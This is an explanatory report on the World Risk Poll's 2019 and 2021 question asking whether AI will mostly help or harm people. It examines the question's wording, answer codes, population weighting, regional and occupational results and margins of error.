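# The World Risk Poll question on whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people

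## The poll and the exact wording of the 2019 question

In 2019, interviewers for the World Risk Poll asked people in 142 countries whether artificial intelligence (AI) would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Forty-one percent said it would mostly help, 30% said mostly harm, and 29% gave neither answer.

The World Risk Poll is an international survey on risk and safety. The polling company Gallup conducts it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a London charity that works to protect life and property at sea, on land and in the air. The poll has run every two years since 2019, in rounds called waves. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that interviewers spoke to 154,195 people in the first wave and 143,459 in the fourth, in 2025.

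The Foundation asked about AI as part of a survey on risk and safety. According to Gallup's *Measuring Risk and Safety Worldwide With Lloyd's Register Foundation*, the charity believes that a safer world depends partly on how people feel about the risks around them, and no worldwide data on those feelings existed. The Foundation therefore added a module of about ten minutes to Gallup's World Poll, which has surveyed people in more than 160 countries on a standard set of questions since 2005 and lets outside organisations add their own. Most of the module concerned everyday dangers such as traffic, unsafe food, crime, storms and injuries at work. Only one item was about AI, and this report calls it the AI question.

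Gallup sampled residents aged 15 and over, about 1,000 in most countries. The methodology appendix to the first wave (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019) lists 3,709 interviews in China, 3,377 in India and only 501 in Jamaica. Interviewers used the telephone in countries where at least 80% of the population had telephone coverage or where telephone polling was customary. In the other countries, which were the majority, they visited people's homes. The samples excluded some areas, often because they were too dangerous or remote for Gallup's staff. These areas hold about a quarter of the population in Chad and about 5% in China, where Xinjiang and Tibet were excluded.

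Response rates probably matter more for a question about technology. The median rate was 80% in Central and Western Africa, but 7% in Northern and Western Europe and 6% in Northern America. Gallup weighted each country's sample to match its population by gender, age and, where it had reliable figures, education or socioeconomic status. This weighting can correct for having too few young men in a sample, but not for people who dislike technology hanging up more often than people of the same age and schooling who like it. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

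*Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) gives the interview dates as 8 May 2019 to 17 January 2020. The Foundation's own country table lists later end dates for Russia (2 February 2020) and Jamaica (17 February 2020). Either way, the last interviews took place nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

### What the interviewers read out

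The AI question is item L4C, the last of three parts of question 4 in the questionnaire that Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) printed at the back of its full report on the first wave. The interviewer began with a stem for all three parts, "Please tell me whether you think each of the following will mostly HELP or ..." (capitals in the original), and then added, "If you don't have an opinion about this, please just say so." The AI item is "Machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence".

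Some respondents will have wanted to know what that meant. The script gave interviewers one reply, "Please think about how you understand this issue", and then had them repeat that respondents could say if they had no opinion. Interviewers had no definition to give, and Gallup had instructed them not to depart from the script.

The Foundation's report prints a shorter version of the question under the charts that break the AI answers down by region, age and gender. This version is about "the use of artificial intelligence" and leaves out the machines, the robots and the invitation. Going by the questionnaire, no respondent heard it, so readers of the report can easily get the wrong idea of what people were asked.

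Most respondents did not hear the English version either. Gallup wrote master questionnaires in six languages, and translators worked from these to produce the local versions. They translated the Ukrainian and Uzbek versions, for instance, from the Russian one. In India alone, interviewers used eleven languages. A second translator or an outside reviewer checked each version. These checks catch mistakes, but they can't ensure that the words for "robot" or "think" have the same associations in every language. A close reading of the English, such as the one below, applies to the other versions only as far as the translators preserved its meaning.

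### Third on a list

Interviewers asked first about genetically modified foods, then about nuclear power for electricity, then about AI. The Foundation explains in its full report that it chose the three for their potential to transform people's lives and economies and for the "highly emotional reaction they can elicit". It calls all three controversial. Respondents therefore heard the AI question after questions about two other controversial technologies, rather than after questions about less disputed ones such as mobile phones and solar panels.

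It is hard to say how much the earlier questions affected the answers about AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019), an account of how the questionnaire was developed, says the designers took care to keep such "order effects" small. Even the direction of any effect isn't clear. Genetically modified food drew the most hostile answers of the three items, and a respondent who has just condemned it may find AI harmless by comparison or may become more suspicious of AI too. The printed questionnaire contains no instruction to rotate the items, so everyone apparently heard them in the same order. If so, the data can't show how the order affected the answers.

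The questions leading up to question 4 were also mostly about danger. Interviewers asked whether the word "risk" made people think of opportunity or danger, whether they felt safer than five years earlier, and what the greatest source of risk to their safety was. Between these questions, they read out a definition of risk that did include the possibility of a reward.

An earlier draft of the question leaned much further towards harm. The AI item was already worded as it is now, but it was seventh in a list of eight that included pesticides, radiation from mobile phones, climate change and self-driving vehicles, and interviewers asked how harmful each could be. The scale ran from "very harmful" to "not harmful at all", so even someone who expected AI to do a great deal of good could give no more favourable answer than "not harmful at all". Gallup tested the draft in 90 long interviews across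 eight countries, asking what people took the questions to mean, and ran a further 90 pilot interviews with a revised version in December 2018. The revision added the choice between help and harm on which the published result depends.

The tests also showed that some respondents with little education found artificial intelligence hard to understand, Lloyd's Register Foundation reports. They had the same trouble with genetically modified food and self-driving vehicles, which many took to be vehicles they drove themselves. Gallup recommended a shorter list, simpler answers and simple explanations of the items. The list became shorter and the answers simpler, but the AI item kept its wording, and interviewers were given only the line telling puzzled respondents to go by their own understanding. This seems defensible, since "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" is already a plain-language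 gloss, and further help from 5,000 interviewers would have introduced many slightly different definitions. However, it left unresolved the difficulty that people had with the gloss.

The draft also included a question about how much people knew about each technology, but the final version did not. The 2019 answers therefore mix people who had followed AI for years with people who first heard of it in the interview, and the poll data cannot be used to separate the two groups directly.

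### What the phrases take in and leave out

The AI item begins with "machines or robots", a phrase that easily covers household robots and self-driving cars. It covers software only for respondents who think of a program as a machine, although much of the AI in use in 2019 was software, such as spam filters, translation tools and systems that rank search results. The verb "think" is also ambiguous. Respondents who believe that machines can't think may take the item to be about something that does not exist yet, while those with a looser notion of thinking may have a phone in mind. The closing words, "often known as artificial intelligence", bring to mind whatever respondents already associate with that name, if anything.

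The script told people to rely on how they understood the issue, so the 30% who answered "mostly harm" may have been judging different things. For example, someone might have thought only of the welding arms in a car factory and answered "mostly harm" because the arms replaced workers. Many such arms repeat a fixed sequence of movements, which an engineer would not normally call AI. Under the poll's instructions, the answer is still not a mistake, and it counts like any other.

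It seems quite possible that asking about "computer programs" instead of "machines or robots" would have produced a different result, since the terms bring such different pictures to mind. The poll can't settle this, because the test interviews and the final questionnaire each used only one wording for the AI item. A test would give randomly chosen groups different terms and compare their answers. Until someone does that with this question, the safest description of the result is one that mentions machines and robots.

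Some published work has interpreted the data less carefully. Neudert and colleagues treat the answers as attitudes to "AI decision making" and conclude that public agencies in many countries will struggle to convince citizens that investing in machine learning is worthwhile. This may be true, but interviewers mentioned neither government nor machine learning, and someone who answered with warehouse robots in mind expressed no view on how a ministry should process benefit claims.

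The word "mostly" does not specify how to weigh help against harm. "Mostly help" could mean that more people gain than lose, that the gains are larger than the losses, or that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. These readings often lead to the same answer, but they can lead to different answers for a respondent who expects large gains and a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose she sees a 95% chance of a benefit worth 1 unit to her country and a 5% chance of a disaster that does 100 units of harm. If she reports what will probably happen, she says "mostly help". If she weighs each outcome by its size and likelihood, she gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, which is about −4, and says "mostly harm". Both answers are consistent with the question's wording. A participant in Gallup's test interviews had the same difficulty with nuclear power, saying "you have to balance the answer" because a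 problem seemed very unlikely but would be a bad one.

An answer of "mostly help" therefore does not mean that the respondent feels safe. The woman in the example could give that answer and still think AI is the most dangerous technology of her lifetime. Elsewhere in the module, the poll measured strength of feeling. Interviewers asked whether climate change was a very serious threat, a somewhat serious threat or no threat at all, and how worried people were about seven hazards, from food to household appliances. AI was not among the seven, and the first wave recorded only whether people thought it would mostly help or mostly harm, not how strongly they felt.

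The question asks only about "people in this country", a limit that summaries of the result tend to omit. The 41% figure for "mostly help" therefore combines judgements about 142 separate places. Someone who expects AI to help her own country and harm others (for example, because automation will enrich her country and ruin its foreign suppliers) should answer "mostly help". If everyone in rich countries reasoned this way, the share answering "mostly help" would rise without anyone expecting AI to be good for humanity.

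The phrase also makes the question about the country rather than the respondent. A translator who is sure he will lose his work to AI, but thinks the country as a whole will benefit, should answer "mostly help". In the draft, Gallup asked separately about harm to people in the country and harm "to you personally", but it kept only the national version. Respondents may not have made the same distinction, since a person worried about his own job might naturally answer with that job in mind.

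The last phrase, "the next 20 years", covers the period from the interview to about 2039. Interviewers used the same period for climate change. The question asks about the whole period, so a person who foresees ten years of lost jobs followed by ten years of better medicine has to weigh the harm against the benefit. It also excludes anything later, so someone who expects machines to be useful until around 2050 but fears they will then escape human control can consistently answer "mostly help".

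## The possible answers and the people who gave no opinion

Some respondents could not choose between help and harm, or did not want to. Interviewers had four more codes for them, which makes six possible answers to the AI question in the questionnaire that Lloyd's Register Foundation printed:

| Code | Answer as printed | Did interviewers mention it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mostly help | Yes |
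| 2 | Mostly harm | Yes |
| 3 | Don't have opinion | Yes, by inviting people to say so |
| 4 | (Neither) | No |
| 98 | (DK), short for "don't know" | No |
| 99 | (Refused) | No |

The brackets mark answers that interviewers could record but did not read out. Another question in the questionnaire, on who is most responsible for safety at work, supports this. It told interviewers to "Read 1-3", which covered the employer, the union and the government. The remaining answers, "(No one else is responsible)", "(DK)" and "(Refused)", are all in brackets. *Talking Risk* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019) also prints an early draft of a question on whether people felt safer than five years before, with "(About the same)" in brackets. The designers later added "about as safe" to the spoken question and removed the brackets.

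Respondents therefore had to volunteer "neither", at least if interviewers kept to the script. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that supervisors checked at least 30% of face-to-face interviews and 15% of telephone interviews, partly to make sure that interviewers read out each question and did not lead people towards an answer.

The published 29% combines the last four codes, which mean quite different things. For example, people who say "neither" usually have a view, though it isn't clear which, while those who give the no-opinion answer claim none. The first question in the module had bracketed codes for "both" and "neither", but the AI question has no code for "both". Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and destroy jobs in equal measure was therefore presumably recorded under "neither", along with someone who thinks robots will never matter in their country. In the test interviews,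 some respondents asked for a "both" option on a question about safety rules, and a few wanted an answer between "good job" and "bad job" on another question.

The "don't know" group is at least as mixed. It includes people who did not understand the question and people who understood it but think nobody can foresee the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation also found that some religious respondents were reluctant to predict the future at all.

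A refusal doesn't show what a person thinks about AI. Interviewers tell all respondents that they may decline any question, according to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026). Refusals were probably rare on the AI question. On the poll's three questions about online risks, "don't know" and "refused" together came to 1% of internet users.

### What inviting "no opinion" does

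In Gallup's draft, interviewers were to ask how harmful AI could be only if the respondent had just said they knew "a lot" or "a little" about it. In the final version, interviewers asked everyone the question, and people who felt they had nothing to say could decline to give an opinion.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether such invitations improve the data. The worry behind them, that people without an opinion will guess, goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the changes looked as if a small group held a steady view and everyone else answered at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. The interviewers had told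 people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything, so a mild invitation evidently doesn't stop all guessing.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested a stronger filter in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one experiment, interviewers asked half the respondents whether they agreed or disagreed that the Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. About 50% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% said, unprompted, that they didn't know. Interviewers told the other half that not everyone has an opinion on such things, and first asked whether they had one. In this group, 39% agreed, 23% disagreed and 38% had no opinion. The filter drew more than a fifth of the sample away from the two main answers, but among people who took a side, the share who agreed changed little, from 59% without the filter to 63% with it.

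Some of the extra 23% may have had an opinion, rather than being people who would otherwise have guessed. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), which covers nine experiments in three household surveys, Jon Krosnick and colleagues concluded that some people who choose "no opinion" do have one but use the option to avoid working it out. People with little schooling and people putting little effort into their answers were the most likely to choose no-opinion options, and more people chose them later in the interview. If the options mainly caught guesses, leaving them out should have made answers less consistent over time, but Krosnick and colleagues found no such loss.

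Both explanations are plausible for the AI question. Without the invitation, people like the pilot respondents who struggled with the AI item might well have guessed. But Gallup puts a face-to-face World Poll interview at about an hour, long enough for people to get tired and say they have no opinion to save effort. The invitation was weaker than Schuman and Presser's, since interviewers read it once, before all three technologies, and did not first ask whether people had an opinion. Its effect may therefore have been smaller than 23 points, but everyone in the poll heard it, so the data cannot show how large the effect was.

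Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to fully explain the 29%. The equivalent figure was 31% for both genetically modified food and nuclear power, which has generated electricity since the 1950s. It was 18% for climate change, where people could choose between three degrees of threat or say they did not know.

### How many people said "don't know"

Lloyd's Register Foundation does not break down the 29% in its full report. Our World in Data's *World Risk Poll* (2023), a set of chart data based on the poll, lists refusals separately but combines "don't know" with the no-opinion answer. Readers can count each code exactly in the full dataset, which is available through Lloyd's Register Foundation's *2019 World Risk Poll* web page.

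The regional table by Neudert and colleagues has a "neither" column and a "do not know" column, which makes a rough estimate possible. The table below weights the "do not know" figures by each region's population aged 15 and over, rounded from United Nations estimates for 2019.

| Region | Aged 15+ (millions) | "Neither" | "Do not know" | "Do not know" (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
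| East Asia | 1,370 | 12% | 18% | 247 |
| South Asia | 1,320 | 17% | 19% | 251 |
| Africa | 780 | 16% | 12% | 94 |
| Europe | 630 | 15% | 5% | 32 |
| Southeast Asia | 490 | 21% | 17% | 83 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 490 | 19% | 6% | 29 |
| North America | 300 | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| Middle East | 250 | 19% | 10% | 25 |
| Central Asia | 60 | 17% | 13% | 8 |
| World | 5,690 | about 16% | about 13.5% | 768 |

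The estimate for "do not know" is 768 ÷ 5,690, or about 13.5%. The regional numbers add up to 769 because of rounding. The same weights give the published figures of 41% for "mostly help" and 30% for "mostly harm", and the two columns in the table add up to 29%. The weights therefore seem good enough, and rounding in the regional percentages could shift the estimate by at most half a point.

The column's contents are less clear. Neudert and colleagues write that respondents could choose between "mostly harm", "mostly help" and "neither". But the third answer offered in the questionnaire was "no opinion", and people had to volunteer "neither". Neither of their tables has a column for "no opinion", yet the rows add up to about 100%, so those answers must be somewhere in the other two columns.

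The North American results are the best evidence that people who gave no opinion were counted under "neither". If they were counted under "do not know", then fewer than one North American in 200 accepted an open invitation to have no opinion, while 12% volunteered an answer that nobody had offered them, which is hard to believe. On the next question, about climate change, interviewers invited people to say if they didn't know, and about 9% of respondents in the American South gave none of the three ratings. If someone had labelled code 3 "neither" when preparing the data, that would also explain the mistake about the choices.

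The results by occupation suggest instead that "do not know" includes the no-opinion answers. The "neither" share barely changes, from 14% of professionals and office workers to 17% of farmers, while "do not know" rises from 3% to 17%. Krosnick's results suggest that no-opinion answers should be more common among people with less schooling, and only the "do not know" column has that pattern. Neudert and colleagues also describe farmers as more likely than others to have no opinion or to abstain, which fits their figures only if the no-opinion answers are counted under "do not know".

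The zero for North America seems the stronger clue, but it isn't conclusive. If the no-opinion answers are under "neither", about 13.5% of the world's adults said "don't know", though that figure may include a few refusals. If they are under "do not know", the true "don't know" share is lower, possibly much lower. The 13.5% estimate is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

### Who did not choose, by age and sex

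Lloyd's Register Foundation breaks the world result down by age and sex in a chart whose third category is "no opinion". The label is misleading because the three categories add up to 100%, so the third must also include "neither", "don't know" and refusals. The last column below is a recalculation that excludes this third category.

| Group | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Remainder | "Mostly help" among those who chose |
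| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women 15–29 | 42% | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Women 30–49 | 39% | 31% | 30% | 56% |
| Women 50–64 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 52% |
| Women 65+ | 28% | 31% | 41% | 47% |
| Men 15–29 | 47% | 30% | 23% | 61% |
| Men 30–49 | 42% | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Men 50–64 | 43% | 27% | 30% | 61% |
| Men 65+ | 40% | 25% | 36% | 62% |

Older men chose both "mostly help" and "mostly harm" less often than young men did. Among men who chose one of these two answers, the balance between them is about the same at 65 as at 20. The Foundation comments that younger people were more likely to see AI as mostly beneficial, perhaps because they are more comfortable with new technology. For men, this is true only in the sense that more of the young chose one of the two answers.

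Among women, the share who expect harm stays at 30% or 31% at every age, while the share who answered "mostly help" falls by 14 points with age and the share who gave neither of these answers rises by the same amount. The poll interviewed different women at each age and did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show whether individual women move from optimism to having no opinion as they get older. The age groups also differ in where they live, since a larger share of the population is over 65 in Japan or Italy than in Nigeria.

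Contact with technology may explain part of the pattern. In the same poll, 59% of women and 68% of men under 30 had used the internet in the past month, compared with 27% of both women and men aged 65 and over. Women in this oldest group were still five percentage points more likely than men to give no opinion.

### Leaving out the remainder

News stories sometimes simplify a poll by dropping everyone who did not pick a side. In this poll, 41% answered "mostly help" and 30% answered "mostly harm", so 71% of respondents would remain. The share for "mostly help" would rise to about 58% (41 ÷ 71), and the share for "mostly harm" to about 42% (30 ÷ 71). This would turn "mostly help" from a minority into a majority and widen its lead from 11 points to about 15.

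The 58% figure is valid only as a share of the people who chose either help or harm. They shouldn't be called "people with an opinion", because those who said "neither" may have an opinion too. If the 16% in the "neither" column really did say "neither", people with an opinion make up 87% of the total, and about 47% of them (41 ÷ 87) expect AI to mostly help.

The share saying "mostly help" might also differ from 58% if everyone were pressed to answer, because the other 29% might not divide in the same way. In Schuman and Presser's experiment, those who took a side despite the filter favoured "agree" by 63% to 37%. Without the filter, "agree" gained 11 points and "disagree" gained 12, so the extra people split almost evenly. An even split of the 29% here would put "mostly help" at about 55%. To stay ahead, "mostly help" would need a little over 9 of the 29 points, or slightly less than a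 third.

Leaving out people who declined to choose between "mostly help" and "mostly harm" can also reverse comparisons between places. Among all respondents, 41% in North America and 37% in Southeast Asia said AI would mostly help. Among those who chose, the figures were 47% and 60%, because only 12% of North Americans declined to choose, compared with 38% of Southeast Asians.

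## What the 2019 results showed

With every answer counted, people around the world rated AI almost exactly as they rated nuclear power, and far better than genetically modified food. Lloyd's Register Foundation published these world figures for 2019:

| Technology | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Nuclear power for electricity | 40% | 29% | 31% |
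| Genetically modified foods | 21% | 48% | 31% |

Views of AI and nuclear power look less alike once rich and poor countries are separated. In low-income economies, 52% of people expected nuclear power to mostly help, compared with 39% in high-income economies. For AI, the shares were 45% and 44%. The Foundation concludes that views of AI had less to do with national wealth.

That comparison covers only low-income and high-income economies, which make up 65 of the 142 countries. Both groups were above the world figure of 41%, so the 77 middle-income countries must together have been below it, even though they include China, where 59% said "mostly help". Without China, the figure for this group must have been lower still. Opinion of AI may therefore vary with wealth after all, with people in middle-income countries the least hopeful.

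The 11-point lead for "mostly help" is smaller than in some other surveys. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a paper on public perceptions of AI, cites the World Risk Poll result alongside a 2017 consumer survey in which 61% expected automation and AI to make society better and 22% expected them to make it worse. But the 2017 survey's question covered automation as well as AI, and its respondents came only from North America, Europe and Asia. The difference between the two polls could be due to the question or the choice of countries as easily as to a change in opinion.

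### Why some publications print 40%

Neudert and colleagues give 40% for "mostly help", one point below the Foundation's figure, and the same 30% for "mostly harm". They calculated these figures from the poll data, weighting each country by its "population size". The Foundation used the population aged 15 and over. If Neudert and colleagues counted children too, that alone could explain the one-point difference. East Asia, the region most favourable to AI, has about 21% of the world's people but 24% of those aged 15 and over, so including children reduces its influence. Applied to the regional percentages in their paper, population figures for all ages give a world share of about 40.3% for "mostly help", and figures for people aged 15 and over give about 40.9%. This explanation is likely but not certain, because they don't state which ages they counted.

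Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) gives the 2019 figure as 40% rather than 41%. It compares the two waves using only the 119 countries surveyed in both, so its 2019 figure leaves out the other 23. Both percentages come from the same 2019 interviews.

### How much East Asia matters

Population weighting means counting each country's answers in proportion to its population. To get the world share for "mostly help", the Foundation in effect multiplied each country's percentage by its number of people aged 15 and over, added up the results and divided by the total number of people that age. Without weighting, the 1,000 interviews in Luxembourg would count for more than a quarter as much as the 3,377 in India.

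Weighting the results by population greatly increases China's influence. Gallup's 3,709 interviews there were 2.4% of all the interviews in the poll. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019*, China had 1.4 billion people, 17.8% of them under 15. That leaves about 1.15 billion, or a fifth of everyone in the world aged 15 and over. Each interview in China therefore represented about 310,000 people, compared with an average of about 37,000 across the poll.

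This kind of weighting is correct if the aim is to describe the world's adults, but it means one region can determine which answer comes out ahead, as removing East Asia from the total shows. The Population Reference Bureau's *International Data* puts the region's population at 1,650 million in mid-2020. If the share of children was the same as in China, about 1,357 million people there were 15 or over. The United Nations counted 5,738 million people aged 15 or over worldwide in 2019, so East Asia's share was about 23.6%.

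In East Asia, 59% of people said AI would mostly help and 11% said it would mostly harm. Taking them out of the world figures gives, for everyone else:

- Mostly help: (41 − 0.236 × 59) ÷ (1 − 0.236) = 35.4%
- Mostly harm: (30 − 0.236 × 11) ÷ (1 − 0.236) = 35.9%

The 11-point lead disappears. The remainder stays at about 29%, because East Asians declined to choose about as often as people elsewhere.

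The population share is an estimate. It combines figures from two years, applies China's age structure to Japan, which has fewer children, and includes North Korea, where Gallup did no interviews. Other plausible shares change the answer only slightly:

| East Asia's assumed share | "Mostly help" elsewhere | "Mostly harm" elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| 23.6% | 35.4% | 35.9% |
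| 25% | 35.0% | 36.3% |

Rounding adds about as much uncertainty. A published 41% could be anything from 40.5% to 41.5%, and the other three percentages are rounded in the same way. With the share fixed at 23.6%, rounding alone allows anything from a 1-point lead for "mostly help" to a 2-point lead for "mostly harm". Combining the largest possible errors from both sources widens the range to between a 2-point lead for help and a 3-point lead for harm. The figures don't show which answer was ahead outside East Asia, but neither was ahead by much.

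The lead for "mostly help" also shrinks if every country is weighted equally. If each country matched its region's average, the result would be about 38% for "mostly help" and 36% for "mostly harm". This estimate is rough because large countries dominate the regional averages too.

### Regions and countries

Neudert and colleagues divide the world into nine regions, leaving out Australia and New Zealand:

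| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Lead for "help" (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Asia | 59% | 11% | +48 |
| Southeast Asia | 37% | 25% | +12 |
| Africa | 41% | 31% | +10 |
| Middle East | 38% | 33% | +5 |
| Central Asia | 36% | 34% | +2 |
| South Asia | 31% | 33% | −2 |
| Europe | 38% | 43% | −5 |
| North America | 41% | 47% | −6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26% | 49% | −23 |

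East Asia was the only region where a majority answered "mostly help". Africans and North Americans were equally likely to give that answer, but differed in how many expected harm. Views also varied considerably within Europe. In Southern Europe, 51% expected AI to mostly harm people, and Neudert and colleagues found the highest share on the continent in Belgium, at over 50%.

They write in their conclusion that people in "South and East Asia" were much more likely to see AI as beneficial. This is true of East Asia, but in South Asia slightly more people expected harm than help. The two regions have similar adult populations, so the claim is wrong about the region where roughly half of these adults live.

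In China, 9% of respondents said AI would mostly harm people, the lowest share of any country, and 59% said it would mostly help. About 85% of East Asia's adults live in China, so its responses largely determine the regional result. The regional share expecting harm was 11%, which implies that roughly a fifth of people in the other East Asian countries expected harm, though rounding makes this figure very approximate.

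People may be more welcoming of AI if their own country develops and sells it, but that can't be the whole explanation for their views. Lloyd's Register Foundation points out that China, Japan and South Korea were leaders in developing AI. The United States was a leader too, yet more North Americans expected harm than help. The 2019 questionnaire did not ask people for their reasons.

### Occupations

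The differences between occupations were smaller than those between regions. Neudert and colleagues give figures for eight groups:

| Occupation | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executives and officials in business or government | 47% | 36% |
| Professionals, such as doctors and teachers | 44% | 39% |
| Clerical, sales and other office workers | 43% | 39% |
| Farmers, fishermen and other agricultural workers | 38% | 28% |
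| Business owners with employees | 37% | 40% |
| Construction and manufacturing workers | 35% | 42% |
| Hired service workers, such as taxi drivers | 35% | 41% |
| Small traders and self-employed people | 35% | 37% |

Neudert and colleagues note that manufacturing and services have a long history of automation, and that AI will probably displace more of this work. Fear of losing their jobs could explain the answers of factory workers and taxi drivers. It explains those of business owners less well, since they were almost as wary as their employees even though they might expect to save on wages. Among farmers, "mostly help" led "mostly harm" by 10 points, close to the 11-point lead among executives, because so few farmers expected harm.

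Some of these differences between occupations could be due to where people live. Farmers are common in much of Asia and Africa, where fewer people expected harm, and rare in North America, so farmers may seem less worried mainly because of the countries they live in. Separating the effects of occupation and country would require comparing people in different occupations, such as factory workers and executives, within the same country.

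The table is also hard to reconcile with the world result. In seven of the eight groups, 36% or more expected harm, compared with 30% of all respondents. Either there were very many farmers, or people without paid work were much less worried, or China carried less weight in this calculation than in the world figure. Neudert and colleagues don't give the size of each group, so the percentages are safer for comparing occupations with one another than with all respondents.

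### Margins of error and response rates

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that chance in drawing the sample would produce. For a simple random sample, in which the pollster draws people independently and everyone has the same chance of selection, the standard formula is:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(P × (1 − P) ÷ n)

Here P is the share giving an answer and n is the number of interviews. When P is 50% and n is 1,000, the margin of error is 3.1 points. If Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure.

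Gallup weighted some respondents more heavily than others, which made its estimates less precise. Lloyd's Register Foundation adjusts for this in its country table, where the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points for the United States, 1.9 for China and 5.4 for Jamaica.

Even these margins are too small for countries where interviewers went door to door. They typically did eight or ten interviews in one neighbourhood, and because neighbours tend to resemble each other, ten interviews on one street provide less information than ten spread across a country. In an example from the Foundation, this effect multiplies the margin by about 1.4, which would raise Brazil's from 3.5 points to 4.8. The margins in the country table don't include this effect, and the size of the effect for the AI question is unknown.

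In North America, "mostly harm" led by 6 points, but chance could have produced that lead. Nearly nine-tenths of the region's people live in the United States, where Gallup did 1,014 interviews, and the margin of error on a lead of this kind in such a sample is about 7 points. The margin is wider for a lead than for a single percentage because a person who switches from "help" to "harm" lowers one figure and raises the other. Europe's 5-point lead is much more reliable because it comes from 39 national samples.

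For the world figure, applying the formula to all 154,195 interviews gives a margin of error of only 0.25 points. That is too small, because so much of the figure depends on about 7,000 interviews in China and India. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a margin of just under 1 point, still far smaller than the 11-point lead.

None of these margins accounts for people who refused to take part or never answered. The median response rate ranged from 6% in Northern America to 80% in Central and Western Africa, and was 38% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 48% in Southeastern Asia. The median for Eastern Asia was 14%, but most countries there used telephone interviews while China used home visits, so this figure is a poor guide to China's response rate.

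A low response rate makes a result more sensitive to differences between people who take part and people who don't. Suppose "mostly harm" is 5 points more common among those who take part. With a response rate of 80%, the missing fifth of the sample would make the result 1 point too high (0.2 × 5). At 6%, the result would be 4.7 points too high (0.94 × 5). The margins of error therefore understate the uncertainty in comparisons between North America and Africa.

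### Distrust of scientists

Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that scepticism about AI was "strongly related" to scepticism about science. It plotted the share of people in each country who answered "mostly harm" against the country's score on an index of trust in scientists, which runs from 1 to 4. In countries with less trust, more people expected harm from AI. The Foundation gives no correlation for this chart, although it does for a similar one on genetically modified food and poverty.

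The chart compares countries, so it doesn't show that people who distrust scientists are the ones who fear AI. A pattern among countries can be absent or even reversed among the people living in them. Inferring one from the other is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

The Foundation's chart shows more worry about AI in countries where fewer people trust scientists, but this pattern can appear even if, within each country, people who trust scientists worry more than those who don't. In one imaginary country, 80% of people trust scientists. Of these, 22% expect AI to do harm, compared with 12% of those who distrust scientists, which makes 20% overall. In a second imaginary country, only 40% trust scientists. Of these, 56% expect harm, compared with 46% of those who distrust scientists, which makes 50% overall.

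People who distrust scientists may well be more sceptical about AI, as the Foundation's heading, "Sceptical about science, sceptical about AI", suggests. The chart's data can't confirm this, because the trust scores come from a separate 2018 survey, the Wellcome Global Monitor, and Gallup drew a new sample for the World Risk Poll. Something else about a country, such as weak institutions or a history of job losses, could also both lower trust in scientists and raise worry about AI.

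### Views on AI in government

Neudert and colleagues had a reason to read the answers as a warning to governments. Their paper was part of a series from the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, which advises world leaders on using AI in public administration, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study*. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) repeated part of this framing by describing the findings as opinions on "using AI in decision-making", though it quoted the question further down.

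Reading the answers as views on government use of AI has some basis in the question's wording, since respondents heard about machines that can "make decisions". But this assumes that people who expect AI to harm their country would also object to a public agency using it, and that people who expect it to help would not. Someone could easily welcome medical robots and still want a human judge, or fear automation in factories and still prefer a computer to a corrupt official. The poll did not measure how often people hold such combinations of views.

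Neudert and colleagues acknowledge that the survey "only included a small number of questions about technology-related risk" and that describing and explaining the differences between groups would take more detailed research. Only one question was about whether AI in general would help or harm. They warn in the next paragraph that public agencies will struggle to win over citizens.

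## The 2021 repeat and what can be compared

The Foundation kept the AI question for the second wave and dropped the ones on genetically modified food and nuclear power. Interviewers began in June 2021 and had finished in almost every country by January 2022. They finished last in Bangladesh, in March. Both waves took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Without the list, the question needed its own introduction to AI. Interviewers now began with "These days, there are machines or robots that can think" and added that these machines "make decisions on their own". The choice between help and harm, the 20-year period and the six answer codes stayed the same.

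In 2021, interviewers told everyone that such machines already exist, which the 2019 wording had left open. The phrase "on their own" also draws attention to the lack of human control, which probably sounds more worrying to most people, though some may find it convenient.

The invitation to have no opinion also changed position. In 2019, interviewers read it once, before asking about the three technologies. In the questionnaire that Lloyd's Register Foundation printed with its 2021 results, it comes last, just before respondents answer. In the foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), a list covering all four waves, it appears only in the reply to respondents who ask what the phrase about machines means. If that list is right, few people would have heard the invitation.

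The results suggest that interviewers did mention the no-opinion answer when they asked about AI. 22% of people gave that answer, and another 8% said they didn't know or refused. When interviewers asked about self-driving cars without offering a no-opinion answer, about 8% gave neither a yes nor a no.

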